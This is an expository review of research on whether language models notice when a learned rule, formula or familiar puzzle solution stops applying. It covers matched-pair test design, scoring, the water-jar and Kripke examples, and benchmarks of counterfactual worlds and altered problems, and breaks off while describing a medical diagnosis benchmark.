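# Testing whether language models recognize the boundaries of a learned rule's validity

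## What it means for a rule to stop holding, and what a test must separate

A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of it, and in the process picks up many generalizations: physics formulas, standard methods for standard puzzles, grammatical patterns, statements like "birds fly", and habits about which software tool to call for which job. Most of these are usually right but wrong under some conditions. A formula may not hold outside the range it was derived for, a standard method may not suit a familiar puzzle that has lost the feature that made it a puzzle, and a tool may stop working. Researchers in several fields have tested whether a model changes its behavior when such a condition changes or keeps applying the generalization. Misapplied rules are easy to miss because they tend to produce clean, plausible answers.

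Terminology varies by field, but a few terms cover all of it. A *rule* is any generalization a model applies to new cases, whether a formula, a solution method, a default statement, a grammatical pattern or a habit of action. Its *validity condition* is what must be true of a case for the rule to give the right answer. A *regime* is a range of conditions within which one rule holds, and the *regime boundary* is where it stops holding. *Inside cases* meet the validity condition and *outside cases* do not. *Overextension* is applying the rule to an outside case, and *overcorrection* is abandoning it on an inside case.

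Whether a case falls outside a rule's range of validity does not depend on how familiar the case looks. The rule of addition still holds for two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. If one word of a famous riddle is changed, the riddle still looks familiar, but the famous answer may no longer be correct.

### An example with numbers

Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes the Earth lose less heat to space. Climate scientists express the size of this effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre, and for carbon dioxide it follows

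F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration, C the new one, and ln the natural logarithm. The relation is one of the cases in an atmospheric-science benchmark by Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*.

Near the starting point the curve is almost straight. Its slope there is 5.35/C₀, which at 280 parts per million (roughly the level before industrialization) is about 0.0191 watts per square metre for each added part per million. A simpler rule is therefore to multiply the increase in concentration by this slope. For a rise from 280 to 290 parts per million, the straight line gives 0.191 and the logarithm gives 0.188, a 1.8% overestimate that few graders would mark wrong. For a doubling to 560, the straight line gives 280 × 5.35/280 = 5.35, which is 44% higher than the logarithm's 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71.

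The straight line becomes inaccurate gradually. At 420 parts per million it overshoots by 23%, and whether that counts as outside the rule's valid range depends on how much error the user can tolerate. A test designer therefore picks cases well to either side of the boundary and omits those near it.

The 290 problem and the 560 problem are worded identically except for the final concentration. They form a *matched pair*, meaning two versions of one problem that differ only in whether the rule holds. The *default answer* to the 560 problem is 5.35, the result of wrongly applying the rule there.

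### Four ways to arrive at 5.35

A model could answer 5.35 to the doubling problem for several reasons. The most obvious is that it did not notice that a doubling is too large a change for the straight line. "Notice" here means only that something in the model's output depends on whether the validity condition holds.

The model may notice the problem but fall back on the slope because it has no replacement rule, in this case a logarithmic formula. The honest response is then *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer or saying that the question cannot be answered as posed.

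A model may also recognize that the rule no longer holds and be able to state the replacement, yet fail to use it. For example, it correctly writes down the logarithm when asked in a separate conversation how forcing depends on concentration, but still multiplies by the slope when given the word problem.

The model may also fail for reasons unrelated to regimes, such as misreading the question or miscalculating. For example, a model that picks the right formula but uses the base-2 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm computes 5.35 × log₂ 2, which is exactly 5.35.

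A score on outside cases records the same zero for all four. Yet the remedies have little in common. A warning that the straight line fails could help a model that overlooked the change, and would do nothing for one that lacks the logarithm. To tell the failures apart, an experimenter has to measure something besides the outside answer. The patterns one would expect, if each failure occurred in pure form, are these:

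| What went wrong | Answer to the inside version | Reply when asked whether the straight line holds at 560 | Reply when asked separately for the correct formula | Answer when the problem includes the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | Right | "Yes" | May or may not give it | Right |
| Noticed, no replacement | Right | "No" | Cannot give it | Right |
| Noticed, did not use the replacement | Right | "No" | Gives it | Usually right |
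| Misread or miscalculated | Often wrong | Usually "no" | Gives it | Often wrong |

In practice, a model can both overlook the change and lack the formula, so pointing out the change still leaves its answer wrong. Asking whether the straight line holds is also a hint, and may prompt a doubt that the model would not otherwise have raised. The question should therefore be asked in a separate run, and also for cases where the line does hold. Repeated failures to write down the logarithm make it more credible that the model has no replacement rule, but they don't prove it, because a model that fails in ten attempts might succeed in the eleventh.

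Changing the numbers is a simple further check that distinguishes two errors that give the same answer at a doubling. For a tripling to 840 parts per million, the straight line gives 10.70 and the base-2 slip gives 8.48, while the right value is 5.88.

### The basic scores

Three scores are common in this field. The table shows them for three invented models, each of which answered 100 matched pairs of problems and labeled every problem according to whether the standard rule is valid there.

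| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside accuracy | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Outside accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Inside minus outside** | **50 points** | **10 points** | **50 points** |
| Wrong outside answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| of which equal to the default answer | 48 | 6 | 48 |
| **Default-answer share** | **80%** | **10%** | **80%** |
| Hit rate (says "invalid" on outside cases) | 30% | 70% | 100% |
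| False-alarm rate (says "invalid" on inside cases) | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| **Hit rate minus false-alarm rate** | **20 points** | **50 points** | **0 points** |

Models A and B look equal on outside accuracy alone, but they differ in *inside minus outside accuracy*. Model A can do this kind of problem but loses the ability when the rule fails, whereas B struggles on both sides. A small gap doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero. A large gap may also arise because the outside problems are harder, as when they require a logarithm instead of a multiplication.

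The *default-answer share* is the fraction of wrong outside answers that equal the default answer, the value the misapplied rule produces. It helps distinguish misapplying the rule from finding outside problems harder. If outside problems were merely harder, wrong answers should scatter, but Model A's cluster on the default. The measure requires default and correct answers that are well separated. It should also be reported with the number of wrong outside answers, because a model with only two, both equal to the default, has a share of 100% despite making few errors.

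Model C gives the same answers as A but declares the rule invalid on every problem. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so the difference between them is zero. The difference is also zero for any model whose verdict ignores the problem, because if it says "invalid" with the same probability p every time, both rates equal p. On a test with only outside cases, C would look like the best detector of the three. Ran and colleagues use the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate to score judgements of validity on their matched problems.

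Even a perfect difference measures only what the model says about the rule. A model can say "invalid" in all the right places and still compute 5.35. It can also answer correctly without telling the two regimes apart. The logarithm is accurate at both 290 and 560 parts per million, so a model that always uses it gets both problems right. Accuracy and stated judgement therefore need separate measurements. Some researchers also measure stated confidence and its *calibration*, the agreement between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right.

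### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists ran tests like this on people long before language models existed. The best known is the water-jar experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. *Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) sets out the classic problems. The solver has three jars of known capacity, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount. Five practice problems share one solution, B − A − 2C. For example, jars of 21, 127 and 3 yield 100 as 127 − 21 − 3 − 3. The next two problems, called "critical", can be solved by the practiced method or a shorter one. Jars of 23, 49 and 3 yield 20 as 49 − 23 − 6, or simply as 23 − 3. The "extinction" problem follows, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here B − A − 2C gives 42, which is wrong, and A − C gives 25.

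In the 1942 study, 56% of 79 college students failed the extinction problem, and 82% of the solutions to the two critical problems before it used the long method. Luchins called this persistence *Einstellung*, German for a set or attitude. The 79 were a selected group, since all had stuck to the long method on the last two practice problems although another route was open. In the groups that Luchins and Luchins tested for the 1996 report, 6% to 22% failed the extinction problem. Luchins and Luchins suggest, among other reasons, that more of these students took mathematical and technical subjects and that some may have heard of the puzzle.

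Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured how hard the extinction problem is without practice, which none of these figures shows. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 95% solved the extinction problem; after forty practice problems, 43% did. So the problem is easy without practice, and practice made people worse at it. These results contradict Luchins's claim that the amount of practice beyond a single problem made no difference. However, the groups were small, with around fourteen people each, and everyone who had done five or ten practice problems solved the extinction problem. The harm on that problem appeared only after twenty or forty, which fits poorly with the high failure rate Luchins found after five.

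In the terms above, the extinction problem is an outside case with a default answer of 42. The critical problems are inside cases, where persisting takes extra effort but still gives the correct answer. Studies of "mental set" in language models do not always separate the two kinds of case. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by adding everything up or by spotting the repeated 7, and counted the steps they took. Both methods are valid, so the experiment has no outside cases and tests only efficiency. The printed answer key is also wrong for three of the twelve problems (it gives 15 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, but the answer is 16). Marked against that key, a solver that made no mistakes would get four out of six on one type of problem and five out of six on the other, which are the best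 scores in the study.

### What finitely many examples leave open

The water jar problems concern a solver who keeps using a learned rule for too long. Philosophers have asked the more basic question of what makes it true that someone has learned this rule and no other. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil protests that this is going on in the same way.

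Saul Kripke sharpened the worry in 1982 into an argument about addition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* is careful to present as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

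Everything you have ever calculated fits quus as well as it fits plus, so the sceptic asks what in your past makes 125 right and 5 wrong. The particular number does not matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, a finite creature will always have some number that it has never gone beyond. One natural reply is that you were disposed all along to answer 125. The sceptic then asks how you know that the disposition was for plus and not for quus. Kripke's own answer is that the community settles which continuations count as right through its continuing practice of correction.

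*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the sceptic's argument to language models. A model's training data and any benchmark are both finite histories of use, so success on a finite set of examples, even unfamiliar ones, does not establish that the model has acquired the rule governing further cases. This seems right, but it is equally true of people and gives no reason to expect models to do worse. Barman and colleagues also claim that we should not expect models to learn rule-following from finite use. As evidence, they present models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they met in training but collapse on longer numbers. The collapse is a real finding, but the sceptic's argument does not predict it, since a learner with finitely many examples may still learn addition. It is also a failure on inside cases,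 because addition holds for numbers of any length.

The puzzle matters for test design because it raises the question of what determines the right answer beyond the boundary. The straight line and the logarithm are a simpler version of plus and quus, since rough measurements between 280 and 290 parts per million would fit both. At 560, physics determines which is correct. Nothing comparable determines the right continuation of a number series or artificial grammar that an experimenter has made up, so a model that continues it in an unintended way has made a mistake only if the examples or instructions ruled that continuation out.

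## Tasks set in worlds with changed rules

A test can make the right answer outside a rule's range clear by stating the new rule in the prompt. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven such tests. They took tasks that language models already did fairly well, changed one convention behind each, told the model about the change and measured how far its accuracy fell.

### One task in two worlds

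Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output f_w(x), where w is the "world", or the conditions under which someone does the task. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The *default world* is the set of conditions assumed in most text, such as base 10. A *changed world*, which Wu and colleagues call counterfactual, differs from the default but need not be exotic. For each world, the experimenter gives the model the task, the input and a description of the world, then compares its answer with f_w(x).

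Addition in base 9 is one example. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its second column counts nines instead of tens. Adding 27 and 35 starts with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine with three left over. That puts 3 in the first column and carries 1 to the second, where 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the right answer is 63. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit gets 62, the default answer. The column-by-column method is the same in both bases, and only the point at which to carry differs. Problems with no carry in either base can't show which base someone used, since the answer is the same in both, as with 21 + 34 = 55.

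A model might score low in base 9 only because it overlooked the words "base 9". Wu and colleagues therefore add a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question about the same world whose answer also differs from the default. For addition, they ask which number comes next. In base 9, 30 follows 28, but a model still counting in base 10 answers 29. To do well on the check, the model has to carry after an 8 and only after an 8.

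If a model passes the check but adds much worse in another base than in base 10, Wu and colleagues infer that its skill is partly tied to base 10. This inference assumes that f_w(x) is about equally hard to work out in both worlds.

### Results from GPT-4's time

These scores are for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023. The prompts asked it to reason step by step, except when it was writing programs.

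| Task | Default world | Changed world | Default score | Changed score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Python, which numbers list positions from 0 | The same, but numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing programs | As above | As above | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
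| Logical deduction | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Usual axes | Axes turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Drawing objects with code | Upright | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Five altered tunings | 42.5% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Recalling a note of a melody | Usual key | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
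| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Usual setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Usual rule | Rule inverted for one attribute | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

Accuracy fell on every task, although GPT-4 usually passed the check. With the axes rotated by 180°, it stated the new directions correctly every time but placed all the objects correctly in only 9% of cases. On chess openings, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its reversion to the default is clearest in the drawings, where the check was to add a line at the top of the canvas. In some examples, GPT-4 moved the line as instructed but left the house upright. For addition, the published tables give only accuracy, so they don't distinguish an answer of 62 from any other mistake.

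The programming task holds some evidence on overcorrection too. The 82.5% and 40.5% in the table come from 53 problems on which the original solution fails once list positions start at 1. On the full set of 164 problems, GPT-4's score fell less, from 87.4% to 68.2%. Subtracting one from the other gives the remaining 111, where an unaltered solution would still pass, and there the score went from about 90% to about 81%. Those are inside cases, so GPT-4 seems to have spoiled some programs that it could have left alone. (Some of its usual solutions may have relied on list positions where the originals did not, which would also lower the score.)

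Models that scored higher in the default world mostly scored higher in the changed one too, and making a task harder lowered both scores. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scores are still somewhat useful for predicting performance in changed worlds, and that a model can both reason and recite. The compass task is an exception. Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% by default, well below GPT-4, but 91% with the axes rotated by 180°.

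### Are changed worlds simply harder?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a task's rules can make the task itself harder. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Melodies are a more awkward case, because a musician asked for the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. They reply that a model could instead store the tune as positions in a scale and work out the notes in any key. The task doesn't require transposing from the usual key, so if a model does this, it is a sign that the model learned the tune in that key.

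The reply works for Wu and colleagues' question of how far a skill depends on default conditions. It works less well for testing whether a model recognizes a rule's boundary, because a model that recalls the usual note and then makes a mistake in transposing it has still recognized that the key is different.

Comparing changed worlds with one another answers the objection better. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, though nothing about base 9 makes it that much harder. It also did better in base 16 (63.0%) than in base 11 (38.4%), although base 16 has more digits to keep track of. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity explains these differences far better than difficulty does.

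Sixteen worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. The model evidently could do most of these sums, but not reliably without examples. Wu and colleagues, however, stress that the gap with base 10 did not close completely. They also hypothesize that people could do the changed tasks given enough time.

### Newer models that are told the rule has changed

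A search found no reruns of the eleven tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the current size of the gap on those tasks is uncertain. The closest study found is *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which gave contrary-to-fact rules to two small models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems and 41.2% under the changed rules, while the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Part of the drop may have another cause if the two problem sets differ in more than their rules. Models this small are also a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

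Logic allows a tighter comparison, because an argument's content can change from believable to absurd while its form stays the same. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar et al., 2025) generated 1,800 such arguments from true hierarchies (Siamese cats are cats, cats are felines) and inverted ones (all cats are Siamese). It instructed eleven models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o3-mini, to reason only from the premises and ignore whether they were true. Across this dataset and five existing ones, the models averaged 72% accuracy when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it contradicted it.

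The arguments in that comparison were valid, so the models were rejecting conclusions that did follow. The gap depended little on the argument's length but heavily on its form. It was small for "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" but exceeded 30 points for "P or Q; not P; therefore Q".

Joishy and colleagues then asked each model, before it reasoned, whether the claim was true in reality. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4. They take this to mean that a model can set its knowledge aside once it has acknowledged the conflict. However, the benefit vanished when a single prompt asked for both the judgment and the reasoning, which is odd if acknowledging the conflict is what helps.

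Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, set out to show that models can follow strange rules at all. They gave models descriptions, but no examples, of invented languages whose rules run against the patterns of ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model setups, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen with and without extended reasoning. For every rule in these first results, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. This refutes the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, but that claim is easy to refute. Wu and colleagues had already found above-chance scores in most of their changed worlds, and showing that a model can follow a strange rule doesn't establish how often it reverts to the ordinary one.

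Open-ended questions leave a model more room for error. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 such questions, including what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single right answer. GPT-5.4 acts as judge and breaks each response into a network of claimed causes and effects. Half the score is the share of causal links that the response itself supports. The other half reflects how well the response meets requirements specific to the question, including faithfulness to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four scored between 52 and 56.

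Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in answers scoring below 60. Drifting from the premise back to the actual world affected 14.5% of these answers from GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% of those from the other models. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common for every model, at 49% to 70%. WhatIfBench has no matching questions about the actual world, and a model might make the same causal errors when explaining real events. The score of 64.6 is therefore not comparable to the gaps that Wu and colleagues measured.

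### Laws that the model has to find

In a harder variant, the experimenter changes a law of nature and doesn't reveal the new one. The model has to infer it from data, usually by choosing experiments in a simulator. In NewtonBench, an early benchmark of this kind, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the benchmark has 27 configurations in each of 12 domains, ranging from an equation on its own to one within a system of known equations.

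*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SciLaws-Parallel, a set of 118 problems. Each problem uses a published law from current research with its structure altered, for example by adding a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose with distance. The model queries a simulator that follows the altered law and then submits a formula. Recovering only the published form scores 0.5, adding most of the new terms scores 0.75, and the complete altered law scores 1, so the scores show when a model falls back on the published law.

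GPT-6 scored highest of the fourteen models, averaging 72.5 out of 100 and recovering the complete law in 42% of problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was second, with an average of 58.7. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through an absorbing substance, all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the full altered version.

In data collected by Huang and colleagues, remembering a published law did not seem to keep models from seeing that it had been changed. Before showing the models any data, they asked each one to write down every published formula from the variable names alone. All fourteen models could do so for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The models later recovered at least the published form 92% of the time on the 11 familiar problems and 61% of the time on the 46 unfamiliar ones. Yet overall they recovered the complete altered law at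 nearly the same rate on both sets, 12% to 13%. If memory were the obstacle, we would expect a lower rate on the familiar problems.

There may still be a weaker effect. Among attempts that got at least as far as the published form, about 14% reached the complete law on familiar problems and about 20% on unfamiliar ones. Remembering the published formula could make a model less likely to look beyond it. It could equally be that a model that works out the published form from data alone is already analyzing the data well, and so is more likely to find the remaining terms.

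*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) departs further from textbook physics, using 22 simulated worlds with features such as hidden particles, extra dimensions or forces that vary over time. The model places test particles, observes their noisy trajectories, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes a world only if the prediction is accurate and the explanation is nearly complete. The prompt includes a warning that the laws of physics may differ from ours. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eleven models, passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% at least once in five.

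Wiemann and colleagues trace most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, an agent took measurements at too few points in time to notice that the force was changing. GPT-5.5 in particular seemed to settle early on a candidate law and then tune its parameters, which gave it the most accurate predictions of any model but weaker explanations than Claude's. A model that does this is persisting with a rule it adopted during the session, which is not necessarily the law of our own world.

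Forcing a model to reconsider its early commitments helps. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents maintain several explicit hypotheses, predict each experiment's result in advance and revise the hypotheses that failed. GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt at DiscoverPhysics rose from 7% to 56%. The 7% baseline is well below the 22% that Wiemann and colleagues report, apparently because *EvoSCM* used only the 11 public worlds, so the improvement is best judged against the study's own baseline. It suggests that GPT-5.5 was capable of finding many of these laws but stopped searching too soon.

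### When nobody announces the change

In most of these tests, the model learns from the prompt that something is different. Wu and colleagues name the new base, and Wiemann and colleagues warn about the physics. A model that does well has followed or found a new rule, but it has not had to notice that the old rule no longer applied. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether it would catch an unannounced change, such as an altered word in a famous riddle or a tool that fails halfway through a job. Failure to register the change is an unlikely cause of GPT-4's low score in base 9, since it usually passed the comprehension check and still got most of the sums wrong. It more likely had trouble applying the new rule or miscalculated.

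*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models discover a changed physical law without being told to look for one. Its framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where it can move objects and build instruments. The model gets no research task and no hint that anything is unusual. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law is altered so that, for instance, two balls rise when they are close together. A run counts as a discovery only if the model's final report states the law with its conditions and supports it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did.

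In some of those failures, the model did not follow up an anomaly. In one scene, a red ball began to move while the model was holding a blue one. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test to investigate, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and carried on with its plan. But the discovery rate does not measure whether a model notices anomalies, because a model can spot one, report it accurately and still score zero for leaving the law incomplete. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge rejected its supporting evidence every time.

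GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%) with the original prompt and 12 of 42 (28.6%) with one that warned that the laws might be altered, stated the task explicitly, and gave a clue about the scene. This difference could be due to chance. Because all three additions were made at once, the effect of the warning also can't be isolated.

The one remaining scene has ordinary physics, so it is an inside case. The judge rejected 36% of the twelve models' reports on it because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without good evidence. One DeepSeek model attributed a ball's longer travel on a decorative grey tile to lower friction, but the ball was already moving before each push.

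## Familiar problems with one condition altered

Researchers take a problem that probably appeared in the model's training data and change a detail so that the known method or answer no longer fits. The prompt doesn't mention the change, so the test shows whether the model catches it unaided. The original problem is the case inside the rule's boundary, and the altered version is the case outside it.

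*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about seating. In the original version, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the solver must find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbors, but the one in the middle must also present second. This happens in two of the six possible orders, so the right answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36, rather than the default answer of 1/12.

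Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved the altered version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it restated the new conditions correctly, then reduced them to "all three must sit together" and answered 1/12.

The main benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2025 and early 2026, and the newest models they tested include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their scores may be a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 perform.

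### Harmless edits as a control

Edits that leave a problem's solution method intact can still lower a model's accuracy, so a drop after an edit does not show that the model misapplied the old method. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, showed this with a children's problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always M + 1, since Alice is also his sister.

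GPT-4 answered four versions of the problem 60 times each. The versions differed only in the two numbers, yet GPT-4 was nearly always right on one and nearly always wrong on another. Simpler questions about the same family caused no such swings, so trouble with reading the numbers or the family relations doesn't explain them. The reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly. An experimenter who happened to change a version GPT-4 gets right into one it gets wrong could easily conclude that GPT-4 had missed a change of rule, although the rule was the same.

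Huang and colleagues therefore had two edits made to each problem. They started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple edit, after which the original method still works, and a hard edit, after which it does not. Both edits change as little text as possible, and both change the answer, so a model that recites the original answer fails either way. These are the accuracies for six of the eighteen models:

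| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Simple minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 points |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 points |

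Simple edits reduce most models' performance only slightly and do not reduce o1-mini's. Its drop on the hard edits must therefore come from something other than new wording or the failure of a memorized answer.

However, the simple edits don't control for difficulty. The hard edits were meant to require deeper understanding and harder techniques. For example, some raise the degree of a polynomial, and others make the numbers too large for trial and error. A model that noticed every change would still lose points on such problems, so the gap between simple and hard edits reflects both overextension and difficulty. A further control would be a set of problems that need the new method but don't resemble familiar ones. It would serve the same purpose as the unpracticed students in Crooks and McNeil's water-jar experiment.

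### The original solution in the prompt

Huang and colleagues also tested models with the original problem and its worked solution in the prompt. On simple edits this helped nearly every model, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58% to 83% and GPT-4o from 62% to 77%. On hard edits most models gained less than five points. o1-mini's score did not change, because the 24 problems it newly solved were offset by 24 it newly failed.

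In their view, the worked solution supplies useful mathematics but also misleads models that do not recognize that it no longer applies. The new failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Some answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same, as Claude's 50% success on the round-table problem illustrates, so one would need to know how many do.

A comparison with unrelated examples also suggests that the original solutions did not strongly mislead the models. On hard edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% with the original solution in the prompt and 40.9% with a randomly chosen solution from the same subject. GPT-4o scored 43.0% and 37.3%, and o1-mini scored 78.5% and 76.0%. The original solution may have misled these models on some problems, but overall it was more useful than a random example.

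### Alterations that make a problem easier

Difficulty is a less plausible explanation when the altered problem is easier than the original. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs for RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). The altered version changes a single Chinese character so that the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

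RoR-Bench has 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs of original and altered problems, mostly from brain teasers and puzzles for children. Each altered problem had to require a completely different approach, and annotators could not change only the numbers. GPT-4o graded the answers of 23 models, with five attempts per text problem. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered versions, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average drop was 52 points. Extended reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the altered problems with it and 26.8% without it.

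Part of the drop comes from selection, because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models already solved well. This inflates the score on the originals, but it does not explain why the score on the altered versions is so low when the questions are this simple.

The image pairs mostly use well-known optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the originals and 18% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% and 34%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the famous illusion. Recognizing the illusion helps with the original picture and question, but can lead a model to skip the detail that has changed.

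In 32 of the text pairs, the altered problem has no solution. One asks for the ball of a different weight, but the balance is inaccurate. No model scored above 15% on these problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%. Unlike unanswerable questions in general, each resembles a familiar problem whose solution the model could give instead of abstaining. An instruction to read the problem literally, plus one example of an unsolvable problem, raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58% but DeepSeek-R1's only to 11%. These scores don't measure how often models wrongly call solvable problems unsolvable.

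*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, many made as trivial as possible. In one, a man must measure out four liters with jugs, one of which already holds exactly four. Leading models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, human graders marked 59.7% of answers correct for OpenAI's o3, 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 29.5% for GPT-4o.

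The models may have lost some points because the answer key was too narrow. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur, and the keyed explanation is that the dog is bald. The graders checked only whether each answer matched the key, so a sensible alternative counted as an error.

### Diagnoses that turn on one finding

Puzzles are artificial, and altered ones often look strange. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to medical diagnosis, where both the original and the altered version can be ordinary cases. The name comes from *Einstellung*, Luchins's word for persisting with a practiced method.

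In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He smokes, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the control version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the diagnosis in the answer key is another collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the diagnosis in the key is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lungs. The model in this example gave the default answer, a collapsed lung.

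MedEinst contains 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues drew them from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, and used language models to rewrite the decisive findings. Their main measure, the *bias trap rate*, covers only the pairs where a model diagnoses the control case correctly. It is the fraction of those pairs where the model gives the altered case the same diagnosis.

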